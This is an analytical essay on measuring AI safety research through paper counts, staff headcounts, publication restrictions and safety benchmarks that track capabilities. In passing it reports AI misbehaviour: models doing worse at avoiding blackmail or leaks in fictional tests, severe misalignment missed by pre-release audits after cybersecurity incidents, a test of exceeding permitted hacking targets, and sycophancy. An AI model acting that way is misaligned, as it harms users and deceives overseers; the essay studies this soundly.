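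The estimated share fell clearly at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from what it did around 2023.

Rounding loses information in this method. If ten titles each have a 40% probability of being about safety, about four should be, but rounding counts none. Dual-purpose research is especially likely to fall near the cut-off, and often can't be classified from its title alone. The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, and if three of six posts concern safety, the 95% interval for the underlying share runs from 12% to 88%. The fitted curve narrows this range by drawing on neighbouring years, but it can't recover much detail.

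The author considered it a bigger problem that the comparison counts front-page blog posts for OpenAI and Anthropic but entries in an index of papers for DeepMind. OpenAI also seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. DeepMind's index is probably a better guide to how its researchers spend their time than either blog. Anthropic's share might also have fallen only because its product teams, such as the one behind the coding tool Claude Code, have started to post more.

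The Future of Life Institute's figures fit this last explanation. Anthropic published almost three times as many papers on extreme risks in 2025 as in 2023, so its safety share could have fallen only if its other output grew even faster. DeepMind published fewer safety papers each year, but its safety share rose slightly. Ranking the two companies by their trends would therefore give opposite results for the count and the share.

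An older study shows how quickly a description of company research goes out of date. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They checked the companies' websites by hand and searched a preprint server for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. Then they sorted the papers into 11 categories:

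| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning | 2 |
| Model organisms (models built to demonstrate misbehaviour) | 1 |
| Safety of several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control (limiting the harm that a misaligned model can do) | 0 |

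The largest category also had the clearest commercial value, because training on human feedback makes a chatbot more helpful. Delaney and colleagues found no control papers and only one on model organisms. By 2026, staff from all three companies were mentoring outside researchers on both topics, according to the Future of Life Institute. Small datasets are also sensitive to mistakes. An error in the 2024 study's code excluded some relevant papers from its first version, and Delaney and colleagues had to publish a correction.

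### Fractional counting

Papers with authors at several institutions raise the question of who gets the credit. Imagine a paper with ten authors, nine at DeepMind and one at Stanford, where the Stanford researcher is the first author. Whole counting gives one paper to each institution. The first-author rule that Delaney and colleagues used for preprints gives DeepMind nothing. Fractional counting gives 0.9 of a paper to DeepMind and 0.1 to Stanford. If $a_p$ of the $A_p$ authors of paper $p$ work at an institution, its total is:

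$$\text{fractional count} = \sum_p \frac{a_p}{A_p}$$

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. A keyword filter and then a language model picked out 1,178 on "safety and reliability", a broad category that includes bias, privacy and performance testing.

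| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, whole count | 795 | 383 |
| Other papers, whole count | 6,104 | 2,157 |
| Safety share, whole count | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Safety papers, fractional count | 438 | 255 |
| Other papers, fractional count | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Safety share, fractional count | 12.2% | 16.7% |

Strauss and colleagues almost certainly mislabel the rows of non-safety papers as "All Generative AI". Adding the 438 safety papers to the 3,140 in the matching row gives 3,578, and adding 255 to 1,272 gives 1,527. These sums match the totals they report when listing papers by institution. The four whole counts also add up to 9,439, the size of the full dataset. A reader who trusted the label would divide 438 by 3,140 and 255 by 1,272 and get safety shares of 14% and 20%, but Strauss and colleagues give 12% and 16% in a footnote.

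Fractional counting cuts the companies' count of safety papers by a third and the universities' by 45%, because authors from other institutions wrote part of these papers. It barely changes the safety share, since it cuts the count of papers on other topics by a similar proportion.

The companies' higher share mostly reflects Google's output of 969 fractional papers, 63% of the company total. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. The sampling also differed by company. The dataset included papers from Google, Meta and Microsoft only if they contained a term such as "language model" or "transformer". OpenAlex lists no papers from Anthropic and few from OpenAI, so Strauss and colleagues took research from those two companies' websites and treated all of it as generative AI research.

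They also searched for topics that matter once people use a system, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. A company could therefore publish a lot of safety research but none on many of the harms from its own products.

Recorded publications fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at DeepMind. The database was probably missing many recent papers. It also shows declines at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which company secrecy can't explain. A real drop at those universities would be surprising, because the three big machine learning conferences accepted 35% more papers in 2024 than in 2023. But missing papers should affect most institutions, and DeepMind's fall was the largest in both absolute and relative terms. Strauss and colleagues suggest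 that DeepMind held back papers for competitive reasons and shifted from pure research towards building Google's Gemini models.

### How selective publication changes the visible share

Suppose a company does 90 capabilities projects and 10 safety projects, so safety is 10% of its work. It publishes 30% of the capabilities projects and 80% of the safety projects. Outsiders see 27 capabilities papers and 8 safety papers, a safety share of 23%. The company then decides that its capabilities results are too valuable to share and publishes only 10% of them. Outsiders now see 9 capabilities papers and the same 8 safety papers, so the visible safety share roughly doubles to 47%, even though safety is still 10% of the company's work.

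The correction has the same form as the one for research that never reaches a conference's main track. If a company publishes a fraction $q_s$ of its safety projects and $q_c$ of its capabilities projects, publication multiplies the true ratio of safety to capabilities work by $q_s/q_c$, which rises from 2.7 to 8 in the example. The table adds two cases in which the company's safety publications fall as well:

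| Case | Safety share of work | Safety papers | Capabilities papers | Visible safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| Company publishes 10% of capabilities projects | 10% | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| It also publishes only 40% of safety projects | 10% | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| It still publishes 80% of safety projects but does half as many | 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |

In the last case, the company halves its safety work, yet its visible safety share is higher than at the start. Counting safety papers would reveal the cut, because their number also halves. DeepMind's figures show a similar pattern, though a drop from 13 safety papers to 9 is small enough to be due to chance.

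The best-documented restrictions are also at DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made research harder to publish. The report relied on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Fortune (2026) describes the rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

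Unlike a ban, an embargo lowers a yearly count of papers only temporarily. If a company with steady output starts in January to delay papers by six months, that year's count loses half of the affected papers, but the next year's count returns to normal. A lasting fall would have to come from the tougher review, from papers that researchers no longer bother to write, or from a change in the work itself.

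Publication rules may also influence where people work. Zeki, a firm that tracks researchers' careers, found that DeepMind began losing more talent to rivals around the time it tightened its rules, according to Fortune. A quarter of the researchers and advanced engineers who left in the past year went to Anthropic. If researchers who want to publish move to companies that let them, those companies will produce a larger share of papers even if total research effort stays the same.

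Companies also withhold safety research. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays a Financial Times report that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Some of that work could easily count as safety research, since much of safety evaluation consists of finding a model's weaknesses. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* also reports hearing from safety researchers at DeepMind that getting resources or permission to publish has become harder.

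The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects similar accounts from current and former employees of leading companies. Some say that safety results go unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns, or are published only after long embargoes. The post states with confidence that this happens but is much more tentative about why, and it lists possible harmless explanations, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

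Companies have good reasons to withhold some safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that publishing a defence can help attackers get around it, so robustness research may be less neglected than it appears from the number of papers. A commenter on *On closed-door AI safety research* says companies also have a commercial reason, because much of their safety research concerns how people can supervise systems whose work they can't easily check, and the same methods help build more capable models.

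Nobody outside the companies knows $q_s$ or $q_c$, but $q_s/q_c$ is probably greater than one, because safety papers improve a company's reputation while capabilities papers help its competitors. It is less clear whether the ratio has grown, since the reported restrictions affect both kinds of work.

### 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees

Counting staff avoids this problem because it includes people whose research is unpublished. When the leading companies declined to say how many safety staff they had, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the number. According to the version of her column in Mint, Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people it estimated the four companies employed. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic,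 OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argued that this showed a disturbing imbalance.

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It used a broad definition that included some people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (which pay people to report flaws). But Olson acknowledged that public data give only a rough approximation and that the search probably missed some staff.

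OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates of their safety staff were too low, but none offered a better figure. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams' work and that the estimate of 119 materially understated how many people there work on reducing risks from advanced AI. OpenAI said its safety teams were large and growing, and DeepMind said that an extensive team contributed to safety across the company. xAI did not reply.

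Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because a count of full-time safety staff leaves out someone who spends a day a week testing a model for dangerous abilities. Counting full-time equivalents would solve this, since 100 such people would count as 20. But only the companies have the information to do this, and they have an obvious interest in reporting a high number. The estimate would also have to be badly wrong to change the overall conclusion, since a safety share of 10% would require about 1,100 safety staff, three times as many as Glass.ai found.

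The 3.4% figure still doesn't compare safety research with capabilities research, because the 11,000 employees include people in sales, law and administration, and the 373 include people who protect current products and may do no research. If only a third of the employees did technical work, the 373 would equal about 10% of that group.

This also makes it risky to compare the staff figure with the 16.7% safety share that Strauss and colleagues found in company papers. The two studies cover different companies and define safety differently, and the staff figure is a share of all employees. Without these differences, the figures would imply that companies publish safety work almost six times as readily as other work.

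The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff were on their safety research teams. Five companies returned its survey, and only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their sizes. Z.ai's team works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from getting around a model's restrictions. This may be why the company has no papers in the institute's count.

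A narrower definition can give a very different trend from the one a company describes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) and only about 16 remained. This was one former employee's tally, and OpenAI may have been hiring other kinds of safety staff at the same time. Yet the institute counted more OpenAI papers in 2024 than in any other year. Papers often appear months after the work, so a company can lose many of its safety researchers before its publication count falls.

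### Safety researchers worldwide

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives the best recent estimate for the whole field. It puts the 2025 total at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical safety research and 500 in other safety work, such as governance. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so technical staff grew by about 26% a year and other staff by about 71%.

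Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 people worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT language model, and that the number had grown sixfold by 2025. That is also growth of nearly 30% a year, though the two estimates may rely on some of the same data.

The 2025 estimate has errors in both directions. One reader, who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, noted that the analysis counted the centre as 25 full-time staff. The centre works broadly across ethics, governance and the humanities, and the reader thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned governing the most transformative AI, so a count limited to that work would be about six. The reader also asked why the analysis included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. If it did leave them out,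 adding the 119 people Glass.ai found at Anthropic would raise the technical total by a fifth.

The number of technical safety staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Safety researchers can't have become eight times as productive in three years, so most of the extra papers must have come from people not included in the staff count and from existing researchers who began submitting to conferences. The falling share of papers from dedicated safety organisations is consistent with the first of these sources.

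The gap is even larger with a broad definition of safety. Georgetown's classifier found about 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024, far more than 600 people could have written. Most of the authors were probably academics who would say they work on robustness, explainability or fairness, and who aren't on lists of safety organisations. The 600 are better understood as people whose main job is safety research at an organisation known for it.

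A full-time researcher is a more consistent unit than a publication, which can be anything from a short blog post to the product of several years' work. Headcounts also don't change when a company tightens its publication rules or a researcher splits one project into three papers. But they give a new fellow the same weight as the leader of a large team, and, as with paper counts, it is hard to decide which work concerns safety.

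A small team can also achieve a great deal. Olson herself notes that a core group of about a dozen people, at a company of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's Nobel Prize-winning work on protein folding.

Headcounts also leave out computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of AI systems far more capable than people, then dissolved the team within a year. A headcount would have recorded only the loss of the researchers. Headcounts miss the money companies give to outsiders too. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, and the people the fund pays won't appear among OpenAI's staff.

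Headcount will become a less reliable measure of research effort as models do more of the research. According to Transformer, current models can already write the code for a safety experiment, run it and plot the results, given a description and some supervision. A team of ten with enough computing power might do work that once needed thirty people. The ratio of safety staff to other staff would remain informative only if models helped capabilities teams equally.

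## Whether more safety papers mean more safety

A safety paper makes AI systems safer only if its result holds up and someone applies it. The same result may also make systems more capable, which can increase the danger. Paper counts measure neither effect, because analysts sort papers by topic.

### One method with two effects

Training language models on human preferences is probably the best-known example of dual-purpose research. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. This can improve safety, since a model that has learned what people want is less likely to misread a request or reply with abuse. But people also prefer answers that are correct and complete, so the same training makes the model better at summarising documents and writing code.

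Gains in capabilities can also raise safety scores. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions, tests how well a model's answers match human preferences. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that some of the best base models, which have not been trained for chat, beat many models that have. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on an alignment test just by making the model larger.

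Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities. They ask researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The method counts as progress on safety if it improves safety by more than ordinary development would have done. One way to write this is:

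$$\text{differential gain} = \Delta S - \beta\,\Delta C$$

Here $\Delta S$ is the gain in safety, $\Delta C$ is the gain in capabilities, and $\beta$ is the number of safety points that models usually gain with each point of capability. If $\beta$ is 0.8, a method that adds 10 points of safety and no capability has a differential gain of 10. A method that adds 10 points of each has a differential gain of 2, because the other 8 points would have come with more capable models anyway.

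Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, where a model must detect inputs unlike those it was trained on. Image classifiers get better at detecting anomalies as they become more accurate, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much. They suggest that cautious researchers should avoid any capability gains, since more capable systems can help or harm safety.

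This stricter version can exclude methods that developers have more reason to adopt because they also improve the product, and a safety method only helps if developers use it. Preference training, for example, might pass the first test and fail the stricter one, even though it has probably affected more deployed systems than most pure safety methods.

Some researchers object that certain safety problems can only be studied on capable systems. For example, an experiment on whether a model can deceive its evaluators won't reveal much if the model is too weak to plan a deception. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important problems can be studied without stronger models, and that plenty of people already work on capabilities, so safety researchers can leave that work to others and study the systems that result.

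I find no flaw in that reply as an argument against building stronger models for the sake of safety research. But it means that some safety work starts only after a dangerous ability exists, and it depends on safety researchers getting access to the systems that have it.

### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

Ren and colleagues tested how often capability gains alone raise safety scores. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and standardised the results on each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 results that varied most between models, and took this sum as each model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation.

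They then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
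| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting computer-generated attack text | GCG | −0.28 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

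For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capabilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. The distinction between capability and safety matters because some of the correlations were negative. The more capable models were more truthful, but they also flattered users more and contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

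The choice of metric can create a link with capabilities. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model is right with probability $a$ and always states confidence $c$, its expected score is:

$$(a-c)^2 + a(1-a)$$

Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time with 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score of 0.24 is worse than the roughly 0.10 of an overconfident model that is right 90% of the time with 99% confidence. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a metric that uses the calibration term alone.

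They recommend that people who create safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capabilities and try to keep that correlation low. They say developers should claim progress on safety only if it has improved more than expected from gains in capabilities. They advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow, because growth alone will probably fix the others.

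A high correlation doesn't prove that safety research on a topic was wasted. Ren and colleagues count it as a success when a new technique makes a safety property improve with scale, and such a technique would raise the correlation. The correlation may also be high because the companies with the most capable models do the most safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 0.70 among base models.

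A benchmark that tracks capabilities can still be useful for comparing two safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that people will use such benchmarks only for that purpose. They point out that Google DeepMind reported one half of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's creators had included that half only as a comparison.

A sample of 26 models is small for sorting benchmarks by a correlation cutoff of 0.4. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.4 runs from about 0.01 to 0.68, and models from the same family aren't really independent. The sorting is much more convincing for TruthfulQA or WMDP than for benchmarks near the cutoff.

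These results matter for almost the whole safety literature, because 94% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted rely on automated metrics. Fewer than 1% use evidence from deployed systems. Ren and colleagues also suggest that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to attract grants. A classifier that reads only titles and abstracts could easily count those papers as safety research.

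### Later tests with newer models

Work from 2026 supports the main warning but makes it harder to divide benchmarks into two groups. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

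Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked models quite differently. Two papers could therefore both report progress on bias, for example, without having improved the same thing.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools. In one of their tests, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. R-Judge results correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 when they averaged the model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 when they used safe records alone. Whether this benchmark tracks capabilities therefore depends on the scoring method.

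Their results also show how unreliable small samples can be. The correlation for safe records was 0.85 with the first nine models but fell to 0.16 with 20. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18 models.

More capable models did not always behave more safely in these newer tests. Wang and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44). *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scores 15 models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Stronger Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher than weaker ones on capability and at most 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm.

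Targeted work can still help. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that training aimed at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than would be expected from general capability gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika had this kind of differential gain in mind, but a paper that produces it counts the same as any other in a paper count.

### What safety papers are about

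More papers would also do little for safety if they left the most serious dangers unstudied. Silva and Oduro and the conference tracker both assigned each safety paper a main topic:

| Topic | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Three conferences, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
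| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check) | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample. Control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. The same four topics make up 4.3% of the tracker's papers, which is over three times their share in that sample but still very little.

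Some of the differences between the two columns arise because the two groups defined their topics differently. The shares for red-teaming and adversarial robustness differ a lot between the two counts, but their combined share is 25% in both. Silva and Oduro also have separate topics for auditing and for tests of harm and trustworthiness, which together contain 104 papers. The tracker has neither topic, so its count for dangerous-capability evaluations may include similar papers.

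The small topics are probably larger than they look, because each paper counts toward only one main topic. A paper that uses interpretability to detect deception could easily count only as interpretability. The tracker also includes 2026, and research on scheming and dangerous capabilities has appeared at these conferences only recently.

Silva and Oduro left out company reports, preprints, workshops and the separate conference track for datasets and benchmarks. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears outside the papers they covered. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its tests of models' abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of scheming and of whether models can do AI research by themselves. Researchers may also have good reasons not to publish details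 of biological risks.

Control is more likely to have been neglected, at least until recently. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it, even though they looked beyond conferences. Papers from the companies' more recent mentoring projects may not have appeared at conferences yet.

Falling shares can also mislead. Silva and Oduro write that agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, almost disappeared as its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. These percentages work out to about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the topic was small throughout, and its share fell because the rest of the field grew.

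No one knows the right mix of topics, so a topic's small share of papers doesn't necessarily mean it gets too little research. But if the fastest-growing topics were those with inexpensive experiments and existing benchmarks, the total number of safety papers could rise quickly while the hardest problems got little extra attention.

### Papers per unit of work

Even within one topic, the number of papers depends on how researchers divide up their results. A team that tests a defence against three kinds of attack can write one paper or three. If all AI researchers start splitting their results into more papers, the number of safety papers rises, but their share of all AI papers changes only if the increase in splitting is larger or smaller among safety researchers than among others.

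Faster writing can also raise the safety share. Suppose safety papers make up 6% of a corpus, and AI tools double the output of safety researchers but raise everyone else's by 50%. The safety share rises to 7.8%, even though no one has moved into the field.

Silva and Oduro's own study shows that models can now do several parts of the work. They had models sort the abstracts and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, check code and revise the text. They don't say how much time this saved, and a before-and-after comparison of paper counts couldn't isolate the effect, because the number of researchers was also growing.

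In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* made it much clearer that the number of papers is no longer a reliable measure of human effort. The company released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a single unreleased model. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The tracker found 744 safety papers at three conferences in 2025, so one comparable release in AI safety could nearly double a year's count.

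Safety research is moving in the same direction. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asked whether models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up the development of their successors. In August, Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude, working as an automated researcher, looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy. It measured success as the fraction of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

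$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}}{s_{\text{perfect}} - s_{\text{before}}}$$

On deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score, and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic. For a model that started at 60 out of 100, that would mean final scores of 94 and 68. Claude found fixes for all ten problems without reducing the models' capabilities, so the results pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen and on models more than four times as large.

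These are a company's results on its own system, and success on a benchmark may not carry over to real use. But if the results hold up, the number of safety papers could soon depend more on computing power than on the number of researchers. That number could also stay flat while safety improved, since a company can apply a fix without publishing a separate paper on it.

### Direct measures of capability and safety

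Analysts can measure progress in capabilities by testing the models, without relying on paper counts. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. AISI found that models completed under 5% of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and over 40% by the time of its report. Newer systems can handle much longer tasks.

Safety has no accepted equivalent, though several organisations have tried to build one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests of dangerous behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. But an average can hide a serious failure. A model that scores 25 on every test gets the same average as one that scores 10 on five tests and 100 on the sixth.

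Averaging is less of a problem for capabilities, because models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same concept. Safety benchmarks agree less with one another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three separate factors to describe the results well. One of these factors, which includes truthfulness, was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses requests.

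Safety scores can also reward models that are merely cautious. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision and recall for the label "unsafe". If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that labels everything unsafe has a precision of $\pi$ and a recall of 1, so:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In the R-Judge benchmark, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this program scored higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

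The most serious failures may also be too rare for ordinary tests to find. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe reliability in "nines", where a system that works 99.99% of the time has four. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/n$. Showing four nines of reliability would take about 30,000 tests without a failure, and each extra nine would take ten times as many. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the tests.

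Another approach is to grade companies. In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), drew on several safety benchmarks but also on practices such as watermarking and protecting users' privacy. A company could therefore raise its grade by adopting better policies, even if its models behaved as before.

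Developers' own tests have also missed serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its production models over time. But it said its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going beyond its permitted targets.

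## What the counts agree on and how they are used in argument

There is no accepted measure of how safe AI systems are, so people who argue about the state of safety research often fall back on paper counts. Those counts put safety anywhere from under 1% to over 12% of AI research:

| Count | Corpus | What counts as safety | Sorting method | Pooled share | Annual share | Safety papers, last year ÷ first year |
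|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | AI research clusters, all years to about 2021 | Robustness, interpretability, reward learning | Citation clusters | 0.8% | | |
| ETO, first release | English-language AI research, 2017–2022 | Broad, including explainability and bias | Trained classifier | 2.5% (reported as 2%) | 1.7% to 3.2% | 4.2 |
| ETO, second release | The same, 2018–2023 | The same | The same | about 2% | | 4.1 |
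| ETO, current data | The same, 2019–2024 | The same | The same | 3.1% | 3.5–4.3% in 2024 | 2.6–4.4 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier systems and misalignment | Language model | 4.2% | 0.3% to 8.3% | 111 |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Frontier systems and misalignment | Language model, two stages | 3.1% | 0.5% to 6.4% | 38 |
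| Roytburg and Miller | Machine learning, language and ethics venues, 2020–2025 | Technical safety, including robustness | Keywords, then language model | 2.8–3.4% | | |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias and privacy | Keywords, then language model | 12.5% | | |

The annual shares in ETO's rows and all the figures for its current data are estimates based on its published totals and growth rates. The table leaves out the Scopus phrase searches because they give no usable share.

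### Why the shares differ

The conference tracker's pooled share looks higher than Silva and Oduro's because the two counts cover different years. For 2020–2025, which both cover, the tracker's share is 3.2% and theirs is 3.1%.

Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between Silva and Oduro's 3.1% and Strauss and colleagues' 12.5%. Strauss and colleagues' category includes bias and privacy, which Silva and Oduro class as ethics. Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics papers together make up 9.2% of their corpus. The rest of the gap could exist because Strauss and colleagues focused on generative AI at leading institutions, or because they included performance testing.

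Definitions also matter more at some venues than at others. Silva and Oduro's screening kept about 97% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled safety or ethics at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, but only 37% at NeurIPS. The disagreement is therefore largest at the big machine learning conferences, where most safety papers appear.

The two Georgetown estimates differ in both numerator and denominator. The safety share in ETO's first release was about three times the share in Toner and Acharya's cluster study, because ETO found twice as many safety papers (30,000 against 15,197) in a corpus about 60% as large (1.2 million papers against 1.9 million). ETO's corpus was smaller because it covered six years, while the cluster study covered all years. The extra safety papers could come from a broader definition, from papers scattered across other clusters or from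 the rapid growth of 2021 and 2022, and the published data don't separate these causes.

Growth rates are harder to reconcile than levels. Between 2019 and 2024, safety's annual share rose more than twelvefold at the tracker's conferences, but only 1.4 to 2.4 times in ETO's data. The tracker's small starting count can't explain a difference this large. The tracker's definition, which fitted few papers in 2019, must explain part of it, and a real shift at the leading conferences that hasn't reached AI research as a whole may explain the rest. Applying the tracker's definition to ETO's corpus would show how much each contributes, but nobody has done this.

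### What every method supports

Safety papers are a small minority in every corpus. Even the broadest definition leaves seven of every eight papers on other subjects.

Safety's share has also risen in all three series that allow a comparison over time: ETO's, the tracker's, and Silva and Oduro's. These series use different definitions and two very different kinds of corpus, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

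The absolute gap has widened too. At the ten conferences Silva and Oduro studied, it grew from about 6,900 papers in 2020 to 17,600 in 2025. It must also have widened in ETO's corpus, where annual AI output grew by tens of thousands of papers each year. People who disagree about whether safety research is keeping pace can therefore cite the same data.

### "A drop in the bucket"

ETO called safety research "still a drop in the bucket" despite its fast growth. On this view, the level matters more than the trend.

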